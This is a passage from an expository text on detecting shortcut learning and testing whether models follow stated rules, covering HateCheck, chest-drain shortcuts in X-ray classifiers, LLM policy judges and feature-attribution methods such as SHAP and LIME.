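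HateCheck has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Röttger and colleagues chose these abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work on online hate. Eighteen groups contain forms of hate. The other eleven contain texts that resemble hate but fail the definition, much as single-failure data contains claimants who resemble eligible ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". The table shows some results for Perspective, a commercial model from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020.

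| Kind of text | Example | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | "I hate immigrants." | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Praise of a group | "I love immigrants." | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | Not hateful | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | "Statements like '…' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | Not hateful | 84.6% |
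| Abuse of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | Not hateful | 95.4% |

Perspective was fairly good at recognizing when a target was not a protected group. It did badly on texts that named a group and contained hostile words but were not hostile, which suggests that it was responding to that combination. Over the whole suite it scored 76.6%. Two BERT models trained on hate-speech datasets scored 63.2% and 60.2%, less than the 68.8% they would have scored by labeling every text hateful.

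Current models do far better on HateCheck. Wang and Song tested four of them in September 2026, and each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) between 95% and 97%. Of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to condemn it, Perspective had classified 27 correctly, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest scorer of the four, classified 146 correctly. The texts have been public since 2020, so the models' training data may include some of them.

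The high averages hid a gap between protected groups that Röttger and colleagues had first found in one of their BERT models. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates that are each repeated for seven protected groups. Wang and Song compared each model's errors for one group with its errors for the other six on the same templates. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For the other two models, the gap was under two points or close to zero.

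Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in the model's stated reasons for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate against women but recognised it for another group. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the answers alone show that the model treats the groups differently.

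### A tube in the X-ray

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which over 70% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. A classifier that depends on drains is little use in practice, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

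Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested for this shortcut by choosing images, since they could not easily edit them. They trained a network on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, half of them showing a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Each of the three test sets had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

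They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table is a new calculation for an imaginary classifier that detects drains perfectly but detects nothing else.

| Positive test images | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14, a second collection | Drain detector |
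|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 | 1.00 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.75 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.50 |

The network did worse without drains in both collections, and an earlier study had found a larger drop on the second one, from 0.94 to 0.77. It still did much better than chance without drains, so it was not only detecting drains. The score on an ordinary test set would probably be close to the middle row, and it would depend on how many of the patients had already received treatment.

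None of these test sets includes images of a drain beside a lung that isn't collapsed. Such images would show whether a drain alone makes the network report a pneumothorax, just as a flat response curve showed that the welfare networks ignored distance. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) includes them in test sets with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. Each set has only 25 images per combination, so a few unusual ones could change a result noticeably.

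X-ray archives seldom record drains, so researchers also need a way to find them. Two data science students labelled the CheXpert images for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. More recent projects use separate classifiers to detect the drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* labelled CheXpert with a classifier that had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and kept only the CheXpert images that received extreme scores.

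*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a drain detector with 97.1% accuracy on held-out images from NEATX, a set of hand-made drain labels. But NEATX covers only patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), as *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) points out. The 97.1% therefore doesn't show how well the detector works on images with a drain but no pneumothorax, which are the images the older test sets lacked.

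### When a change alters more than one thing

In natural data it is hard to be sure that only the target condition varies. Doctors may be more likely to insert a drain when the collapse is large, and a large collapse may be easier to see. Some of the fall from 0.847 to 0.767 could then come from smaller collapses rather than missing drains. Comparing patients with collapses of similar size would help separate these effects, but someone would have to measure the collapses first.

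Editing an image avoids this if the edit does not change the disease's appearance. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a skin cancer study in which adding surgical pen marks to pictures of lesions could reverse a network's answer. The lesion itself did not change, so the marks must have caused the reversal. Removing a drain from an X-ray is harder, because an editor has to invent whatever was behind it.

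Gardner and colleagues also made contrast sets for a task in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" in the sentence alters only the number. To change a photograph, they replaced it with a similar one from the web, which also changed the dogs, lighting and background. In one of their film reviews, the edit turns a "promising" premise into a "perfect" one, makes "copious" gags "hilarious" and rewrites the verdict. If a model still classifies the review as negative, it has missed at least one of these changes, but the tester can't tell which.

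Even swapping one word can change more than the tester intended. Wang and Song treat "women" and "trans people" as interchangeable in their templates, so they count any difference in a model's answers as an inconsistency. But "that woman" is a common way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. HateCheck's definition counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets someone for being a member of the group. A careful reader might therefore decide that a threat to murder "that woman" is a crime but not hate speech, and judge the same threat against "that trans person" differently.

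This could explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

### Shortcuts nobody thought of

HANS can detect only the three shortcuts it was designed to test. A model could pass it and still depend on sentence length or on particular words. HateCheck used interviews to widen the range of possible weaknesses it tests, but it likewise warns that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent.

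A later test of Perspective suggests that a classifier can do well on HateCheck's short sentences and still misjudge swearing in other texts. On HateCheck, Perspective correctly classified 98% of the non-hateful texts that contain swearing. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on texts written by language models. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the non-hateful texts from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 53% of the non-hateful GPT-4 texts, compared with 17% of the GPT-3.5 ones. It is only a likely cause of the errors, because the two models' texts surely differ in other ways and Perspective may have changed since the HateCheck test in 2020.

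*UNMASK* (2026) automatically searches the training data for possible shortcuts, screens them statistically and then uses them to train a model that relies on them less. As an independent check, the paper tests models on the HANS pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. Ordinary BERT got 9.5% of these right. Accuracy was about 40% when the shortcuts came from simple word statistics or from a language model's suggestions alone, and 54% with UNMASK.

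UNMASK can express clues that single-word statistics cannot, such as the ratio between the lengths of the two sentences. The 54% is an average of three training runs with a spread of 19 points, so its lead over the simpler methods is uncertain. HANS can confirm the discovery only of shortcuts that people already suspected in 2019, so the check still has the limitation it was meant to overcome.

### Shortcuts in the test set

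The people who build a test set can introduce new shortcuts. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) examined a public collection of 500 Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) comments labeled for misogyny. Whoever prepared it had replaced offensive words with placeholders. Only misogynistic comments contained placeholders, so a rule that looked only for them was right every time.

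Simple classifiers still had an F1 score of about 1.00 (the maximum is 1) after the placeholders in every comment were replaced with neutral wording, because the misogynistic comments were about women and the others were mostly office chatter. The 500 comments also came from only 61 templates, so the training set contained near-copies of the test comments. When Yadav and Bhardwaj kept all comments from the same template on one side of the split, scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93.

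They then generated 416 new comments in which neither clue predicts whether a comment is misogynistic. Half of the comments with a slur are misogynistic and half condemn the slur, so a rule based only on slurs scores exactly 50% on them. The same holds for comments that mention women. The best of five simple classifiers got 85% of the comments right, and it got both comments right in 71% of the pairs.

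This repeats the tabular procedure, fixing the share of positive cases separately for each suspected clue, which protects against those clues. A frontier language model scored 100% on the set, so the set can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

An uneven test set can also create a misleading difference between groups. In Wang and Song's results, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged texts about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and HateCheck has such texts for only some groups. On templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for texts about Black people was 3.6 points. The model does have trouble with reclaimed slurs, but the raw figures made this look like a general bias about Black people.

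### Whose label is right?

A network is wrong if it rejects a claimant who is eligible under the formula, but when a model's output differs from a human label, the label may be wrong, or the definition may allow both answers.

Röttger and colleagues dealt with this by testing only cases that people agree on. Five annotators judged each text, and the researchers removed 173 texts because fewer than four annotators had supported the label or the template. They left out humour because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. This makes the labels reliable, but the suite does not test the cases on which moderators most need help.

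All four of Wang and Song's models still got the same 26 texts wrong, when independent errors would have produced about three such texts. Of these, 24 abuse an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful, but the models use a broader definition of hate speech. Calling these 24 errors a shortcut would be misleading, because many people would also call such abuse hate speech.

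The definition can be unclear. HateCheck treats immigrants as protected by their national origin, but its definition doesn't mention immigration status. When Wang and Song put that definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed more of the hate against immigrants, and its excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's stated reason was that immigrants were not on the definition's list. A lawyer might well read the list the same way, so a tester would have to decide whether it covers immigrants before running the test, as with the two readings of the Dutch rule on justification.

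Checking labels with many human judges is slow and expensive, so it is tempting to use language models instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this substitution on pairs of sentences in which only one is supposed to be acceptable. In 19 of 348 English pairs, no more than half of the human judges agreed with the label. For example, about 20 people compared "James is pleasant to flee from" with "James is apt to flee from", and only half preferred the first, which is the one labeled acceptable.

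Three current language models, asked to choose the better sentence, found between 9% and 20% of those 19 pairs. A single human judge found 47%. The models also rejected labels that people supported, and these rejections were not random. Across English and Quebec French, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on the human-supported pairs that the chosen checking model rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting the rejected pairs therefore raised the smaller models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect. The ten models' ranking hardly changed, but deleting the rejected pairs made all of them look more capable than they were.

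In the Hinglish test, Yadav and Bhardwaj treat the frontier model's perfect score as independent confirmation of their labels. But the half of their leading example labelled misogynistic translates as "She was called" followed by a slur, which a woman reporting abuse could also write. Several human judges might have disagreed about that label, and the model's perfect score doesn't show where such disagreements would occur.

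## Testing language models that are told the rule

The networks in the earlier sections had to infer a rule from labelled cases, but a language model can be given the rule in its prompt. For example, a benefits office could enter the six conditions of the hospital benefit and the details of a claim, then ask whether the claimant is eligible.

A test of a trained network checks whether training made it respond to age. A language model can be told that men qualify at 65, but its answer may still come from pension rules in its training data, or from only some of the six conditions. The test therefore has to check whether the stated condition controls the answer. If it does, the answer changes when an edit to the condition or to the claimant's age should change it, and otherwise stays the same.

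### Changing a fact and changing the rule

One test changes the case so that it fails one condition of the rule. For example, a man of 67 who meets every other condition qualifies for the benefit. If a tester lowers his age to 63 and changes nothing else, the model should answer that he does not qualify. This is a condition test set with the rule printed above each case.

The other test changes the rule but keeps the case the same. If the tester raises the pension age for men from 65 to 70, the model should refuse the 67-year-old man but still approve a 72-year-old man. The table compares the correct answers with those of three imaginary models.

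| Model | Rule says 65: men of 63, 67, 72 | Rule says 70: men of 63, 67, 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Refuse, approve, approve | Refuse, refuse, approve |
| Ignores age | Approve, approve, approve | Approve, approve, approve |
| Remembers 65 from training | Refuse, approve, approve | Refuse, approve, approve |
| Refuses everyone when the rule looks strict | Refuse, approve, approve | Refuse, refuse, refuse |

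Changing the man's age under the original rule exposes only the model that ignores age. Changing the rule exposes the model that has memorized the age 65, while the model that reacts to the rule's strictness is wrong only about the 72-year-old man. The tester therefore needs some cases where the edit changes the correct answer and others where it doesn't.

Most edits to the rule reverse the correct outcome in few cases. The new pension age changes the outcome only for men aged 65 to 69 who meet every other condition, so a model that ignored it would lose almost no accuracy on a random sample of claims. Swapping "in-patient" and "out-patient" in the distance condition, however, reverses the correct outcome of every case in the distance set, so a model that still applied the old wording would score zero on that set.

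Changing one fact in a written case takes care. *PROSE* (2026), a paper on predicting criminal judgments, includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a guilty case as an innocent one by changing a single element of the offence. The new version must describe the same case, without any sentence that contradicts the change. If the accused committed the crime repeatedly, the change must cover every act that would be enough to establish the charge. The model may not add self-defence or mental disorder, because either would bring in a different legal doctrine. The contributions condition needs similar care, because a claimant who has paid for all five years still qualifies if one of those years is removed.

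### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, built puzzles around one short rule: believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. In one example, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody says that Bob is lying, so the model should not believe Alice.

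A program makes the puzzles harder by adding witnesses, and it varies the names and statements so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. In the simplest version, each new witness accuses the previous one, which reverses the correct answer. On puzzles with 1 to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. Most models believed the first witness too often. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 puzzles it received.

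The branching puzzles, in which several chains of witnesses can lead back to Alice, were harder. Only 225 of the 2,540 had the answer "yes". The separate rates below are new calculations from the published scores. (For the puzzles in their original order, the paper's columns for precision and recall are interchanged.)

| Model | Order of the sentences | "Yes" puzzles right | "No" puzzles right | Accuracy |
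|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 95% | 48% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 76% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 79% | 88% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 35% | 95% | 89.7% |
| Always "no" | Either | 0% | 100% | 91.1% |

Shuffling the sentences changed many answers, although the rule does not depend on their order. After shuffling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly, but it lost more than half of its correct "yes" answers. On 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, o1-preview scored 91.6%. In all 22 of its mistakes, it accepted a witness's testimony when it should not have.

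These were the models available in January 2025, and their failures are weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026. The method remains more useful than the results, because a tester can add witnesses and branches until a current model starts to fail.

### Withholding or amending the law

Real law is harder to test because a model may have learned it in training. For *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (August 2026) wrote 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law. They asked each question with no law provided, with the governing section and four others from the same act, and with five sections that did not include the governing one. A response counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four orders of the options, which would happen 0.4% of the time with random guessing.

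| Model | No law | Governing section included | Governing section replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

All six models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and five of them clearly used the governing section. But the best model answered 77% of the questions correctly without seeing any law, so most of its 94% score with the section doesn't show that it read the section. Rewriting the section so that a different option is correct would test whether the model uses it on those questions too.

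Mahadi and colleagues then trained the models further on questions paired with the governing section of law. Qwen3.5-0.8B improved by 13 points when tested without the section and by 14 points with it, so training improved its recall or guessing but not its reliance on the section. None of the six models showed a clear increase in reliance. The scoring method could also greatly exaggerate an improvement. One trained version of Qwen3.5-2B appeared to gain 50 points on bar examination questions when a program accepted only answers in the exact format taught in training, but the gain was three points when the researchers read the model's preferred letter directly.

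Amended statutes provide ready-made edits to a rule. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 open-weight models questions from decided Thai cases, along with either the legal text in force on the day of the decision or the current text. In one case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The statute did not list siblings as heirs at the time, but a 2015 version does. One model refused the claim, as the court had, when given the old text and approved it when given the new one.

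Giving the models the current text lowered their average score by 0.45 points (on a ten-point scale) on 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, but made no difference on 331 questions where only the wording had changed. The lower score is a good sign because it means the models followed the text they were given. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, because the score also covers the reasoning, and an amendment can change a rule without affecting the case at hand.

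### Policies that conflict with training

Companies often use a language model, which researchers call a judge, to decide whether a text breaks a written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether users' requests were safe. Removing the policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by at most about two points. The judges had already learned a similar policy in training, so their accuracy when given the policy could not show whether they used it.

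The researchers then edited the policy. One version labeled every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another labeled any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their answers on average, although the edited policies required them to change more than 15%.

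The judges had not simply misunderstood the policies. They responded to the edits more than twice as often when the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". Most of them also applied an absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, without a mistake. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misjudged 15% to 45% of the requests that were harmful in the usual sense but unrelated to sport.

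These judges resemble the imaginary model that learned a pension age of 65. Because the hospital benefit is fictional, a model has no earlier version of its rule to use instead of the one it is given. A perfect score on the benefit would therefore not show that the model can follow a real policy that contradicts its training.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges with both edits that should change their verdicts and rewordings that should not. The judges read logs of what AI agents had done. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Across five judges, 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. This is a much stronger response than Alloula and colleagues found, perhaps because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases, where verdicts are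 easier to change. But they checked only the direction of the changes, so a judge that became lenient about everything would also pass.

Three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the original meaning. The researchers also ran identical prompts several times, since a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Beyond that variation, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The largest effect of any equivalent rewording was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash. By Weng and colleagues' own figures, real changes had a far larger effect than cosmetic ones, although they conclude that judges respond to both with comparable strength.

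The lenient policy changed 59% of the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the five models, all in the right direction. Rewording changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. The researchers still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts came from rewordings on clear cases. That share is not corrected for verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated, so it may only show that the model is sometimes inconsistent.

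Rewording a rule can also change its meaning unintentionally. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that small edits to five ambiguous rules removed nearly all the disagreement between models about how to apply them. One edit turned a ban on promoting something into a duty to oppose it. When two versions of a clause produce different verdicts, the tester should check whether the clause was unclear before concluding that the model ignored it.

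A simpler test is to replace the whole clause. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide whether a chatbot's answer broke a clause of a professional code of ethics. They took 300 answers that the judge had marked as breaches and swapped the clause for one from another profession's code. The judge no longer marked the answer as a breach in 91% of cases.

When given a different clause from the same code, the judge withdrew only 69% of its findings of a breach, but some of those clauses did apply to the answer. A reader who had not seen the verdicts checked a sample of 30 and found that the clause applied in nine. The judge still found a breach in five of those nine and in only one of the other 21. The researchers didn't test whether the judge would find a new breach when a relevant clause replaced an irrelevant one.

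### When a record contradicts the documents

An office may give a model the rule, the case and a record of facts that someone has already checked. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026), Shah, Kakade and Patel tested what happens when such a record has gaps. They used the RFC series, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The LLM judges had to say whether an answer cited a document that a newer one had replaced.

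Each outdated citation had matched controls. One kept the answer but changed the date in the question to before the cited document was replaced, which made the citation correct. In a pilot, the older open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 correct citations in these controls. It was rejecting old documents without comparing dates, which the catch rate alone would not have shown. The four judges in the main experiment wrongly objected to at most three of these controls.

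With a correct record of replacements, those four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The judges could still see the titles, dates and summaries of both documents.

| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning that it was incomplete |
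|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

The welfare equivalent is a file in which the birth certificate shows that the claimant is 58 but a database entry reads "age condition met". Trusting such a record can be reasonable, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it might be wrong, but a judge that only repeats the record adds no information.

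The warning did not make the judges better at weighing the two sources. Another set of controls cited older documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The faulty record was correct about these 48 controls, and GPT-5.5 flagged none of them when it had the record without the warning. With the warning, it flagged eight, the same number as with no record. It seems to have gone back to judging by the documents alone, even where the record was right.

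### Scoring each step

A model can get some of a rule's conditions right and others wrong, so some researchers grade the steps separately. *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models the facts and claims of 1,000 Chinese tort cases. GPT-4o graded seven items in each response, including the parties, the applicable statutes, the division of liability and the damages, against the court's decision. Human reviewers agreed with 94.9% of a sample of 300 grades.

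| Item | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, told the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Defendants | 87.1 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Type of dispute | 9.9 | 28.7 | 58.4 |
| Statutes | 10.4 | 12.5 | 44.3 |
| Liability | 18.1 | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| Damages | 20.1 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Judgment | 18.7 | 27.9 | 42.9 |
| Overall | 41.2 | 45.4 | 60.8 |

The overall score gives two points to most items and one point each to the type of dispute and the judgment. With that weighting, GPT-4o earned about three-quarters of its total by naming the plaintiffs and defendants. Without those two items, DeepSeek-R1's score would rise from 21 to 44 when the prompt set out the steps of the analysis, a much larger change than in its overall score.

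The models in this test had to find the relevant statutes themselves, so a low score on liability may mean that a model applied the wrong law correctly. Supplying the statutes would separate errors in finding the law from errors in applying it. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

Separate grades are most useful when each one depends only on its own item. Changing the clause but not the answer can test this. In Anichkov and colleagues' experiment, the judge recorded separately whether an answer broke the clause, whether it carried out the request, and whether it refused or warned. Swapping in a clause from another profession changed the first grade in 272 of the 300 cases. The other two grades should have stayed the same because the answer had not changed. The second changed in one case and the third in seven.

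### Does written reasoning show which conditions a model used?

Language models, unlike the welfare networks, can explain their answers. If those explanations were reliable, a tester could read them to find out which conditions a model had applied.

Sometimes an explanation reveals a missed condition. In the puzzle about Alice and the train, GPT-4o mentioned Bob's accusation but left it out of the conclusion. It called Dan "the key" and decided that the train was late. Steging and colleagues inferred that the model reads from the top and assumes that the first statement is true. This would make it answer "yes" too often when the statements are in their original order and less often when they are shuffled, and its answers over the 2,540 puzzles fit both predictions. In Wang and Song's tests, the reason Hy4 Preview gave for missing hate speech against immigrants also matched the pattern of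 its errors.

In longer chains of witnesses, GPT-4o often rejected an accusation because nobody had corroborated it, but with only two witnesses, it almost always accepted an equally uncorroborated accusation. Some other factor, perhaps the length of the chain, must therefore have determined when the model required corroboration.

The wording of an explanation can also mislead readers about what influenced a verdict. The judge that Anichkov and colleagues tested also received two fields of notes left over from building each task. Its explanations reused more words from these notes than from the clause. Yet removing the notes reversed only about 13% of its findings of a breach, while replacing the clause with one from another profession reversed 91%.

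A model's explanations can also leave out something the model can detect. With the faulty record, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23 of the 24 outdated citations without comment. Shah and colleagues then added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons a judge could give, and Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24. GPT-5.5 chose it twice, Gemma three times and Claude Opus 4.5 never. Gemini may have already detected the conflict but had no way to report it, or the new option may have prompted it to check for one.

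A tester can treat an explanation as a set of predictions and check them by editing the case. Suppose a model refuses the 58-year-old man with £5,000 in capital and explains that he is too young and has too much money. If both reasons count, the model should still refuse him when the tester only reduces his capital to £2,000 or only raises his age to 67, but should approve him when the tester makes both changes. If the model approves him after only his capital is reduced, his age played no part in the refusal, contrary to the explanation.

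One changed answer is weak evidence, because some of the judges that Weng and colleagues tested gave inconsistent answers on 5% to 7% of repeated runs. The tester should run each version of the claim several times and compare how often the model approves it.

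## Looking inside the network for the conditions

A condition test set can show that a network approves people of 40, but not how the network reaches that answer. Researchers investigate this in three main ways. Feature attribution measures how much each input feature affects the output. Probes read the network's activations, and interventions change those activations. Activations are the numbers that the network's hidden nodes produce for a given case.

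### Running the network backwards

Bench-Capon's reversed network was an early attempt at feature attribution. Bench-Capon describes it as a second network, trained on the same kind of data with inputs and outputs swapped. Its outputs therefore describe the claimants in the data, not the classifier. When given "eligible" as input, it can at best return the average value of each feature among eligible claimants.

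The middle column below is a new calculation of those averages. It uses the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues later published, scaled from 0 to 1 (so an age of 80 is 0.8), and assumes equal numbers of men and women, and of in-patients and out-patients.

| Feature | Average among eligible claimants | Output of the reversed network |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1 | 0.995 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.016 |
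| Each of the five contributions | 0.83 | 0.797 to 0.920 |
| Capital | 0.15 | 0.118 |
| Age | 0.81 | 0.779 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| Distance | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Patient type | 0.5 | 0.409 |
| The two most extreme noise features | 0.5 | 0.776 and 0.720 |

The two columns are close for the features that differ most from 0.5. The method missed the distance condition because half of the eligible claimants live near an in-patient and half live far from an out-patient, so distance and patient type both average about 0.5. The reversed network would give the same output whether the classifier applied the distance condition perfectly or ignored it. Sex should also average 0.5. Its value of 0.354 may be an accident of training, since two noise features are further from 0.5.

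### SHAP and LIME

Newer attribution methods examine the classifier itself. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, records the network's output for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights show how much each feature contributed. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the network's output for this case and its average output.

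In their 2021 study of explainable AI, Steging and colleagues applied both methods to the welfare networks. One example is an 84-year-old woman who has paid four of her five contributions, has £1,569 in capital and lives 74 miles from the hospital where her husband is an out-patient. A network trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases correctly approved her. Most of the relevant features had a large influence on this decision, and only the missing contribution counted noticeably against her. Sex had little influence, which is correct for a claimant of 84. Distance and patient type also had little influence, although she qualifies only because she has the right combination of the two.

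The researchers then averaged the SHAP values over 500 test cases. For a network trained on 2,400 cases, sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the noise. The chart therefore showed that the network had not learned the distance condition. For a network trained on 50,000 cases, distance and patient type both had a large influence, and the chart looked much as it should. But such networks scored only 64% on the distance set, so they used the right features but did not apply the condition correctly.

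A short bar can also be misleading. Sex decides the outcome only for claimants between 60 and 64, so its average influence should be small even in a perfect network. Steging and colleagues found a fairly low value for sex in networks that had learned the age condition much better. To interpret the chart, a reader has to know how large each bar should be, which depends on the rule and the cases in the sample.

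### Why the chart cannot show the rule

A network can use the right features in the wrong way and still produce the right chart, as a small calculation shows. The distance condition holds when exactly one of a and b is true, where a is "the patient is an out-patient" and b is "the hospital is less than 50 miles away". Suppose a and b are independent and each is true half the time.

Consider the spouse of an out-patient who lives far away, so that a is true, b is false and the correct output is 1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.5. It is still 0.5 when only one of them is known, because the other could go either way. Only both together settle the output. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of what it adds over every order in which the features could become known:

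```
a first, then b:   a adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0     b adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
b first, then a:   b adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0     a adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Shapley value of a = (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25
Shapley value of b = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25
```

If the correct output is 0, both values are −0.25. If the rule is reversed, so that the output is 1 when both features are true or both are false, every value changes sign but keeps its size. A chart of average sizes has two bars of 0.25 for either rule, so a network that approved exactly the wrong people would produce the same chart as one that made no mistakes.

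The same is true of less extreme errors. If a network has learned the condition as an ordinary "or", it will wrongly approve the spouse of an out-patient who lives next door to the hospital. Each feature has a value of size 0.375 in two of the four combinations and 0.125 in the other two, which again averages 0.25. The signed values for individual cases would reveal the mistake, but only to someone who already knew the correct outcomes and could check the network's answers against them directly.

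Shapley values still improve on the reversed network because they detect that both features matter. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) shows that, for an exclusive "or", measures relating one feature at a time to the outcome miss both features, while SHAP gives them equal weight. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave all the weight to one feature.

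A more basic objection to Shapley values is that they can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that this happens for some classifiers and predictions, but their proof does not show how often it happens in practice.

### What a lawyer made of the highlighted passages

For text, attribution usually means highlighting the passages that influenced the prediction. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked whether such passages would satisfy a lawyer. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The model reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then extracted passages with two techniques. MaRC searches for a short selection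 of text that preserves the model's prediction, and ISR chooses an attribution method for each case from several, including LIME.

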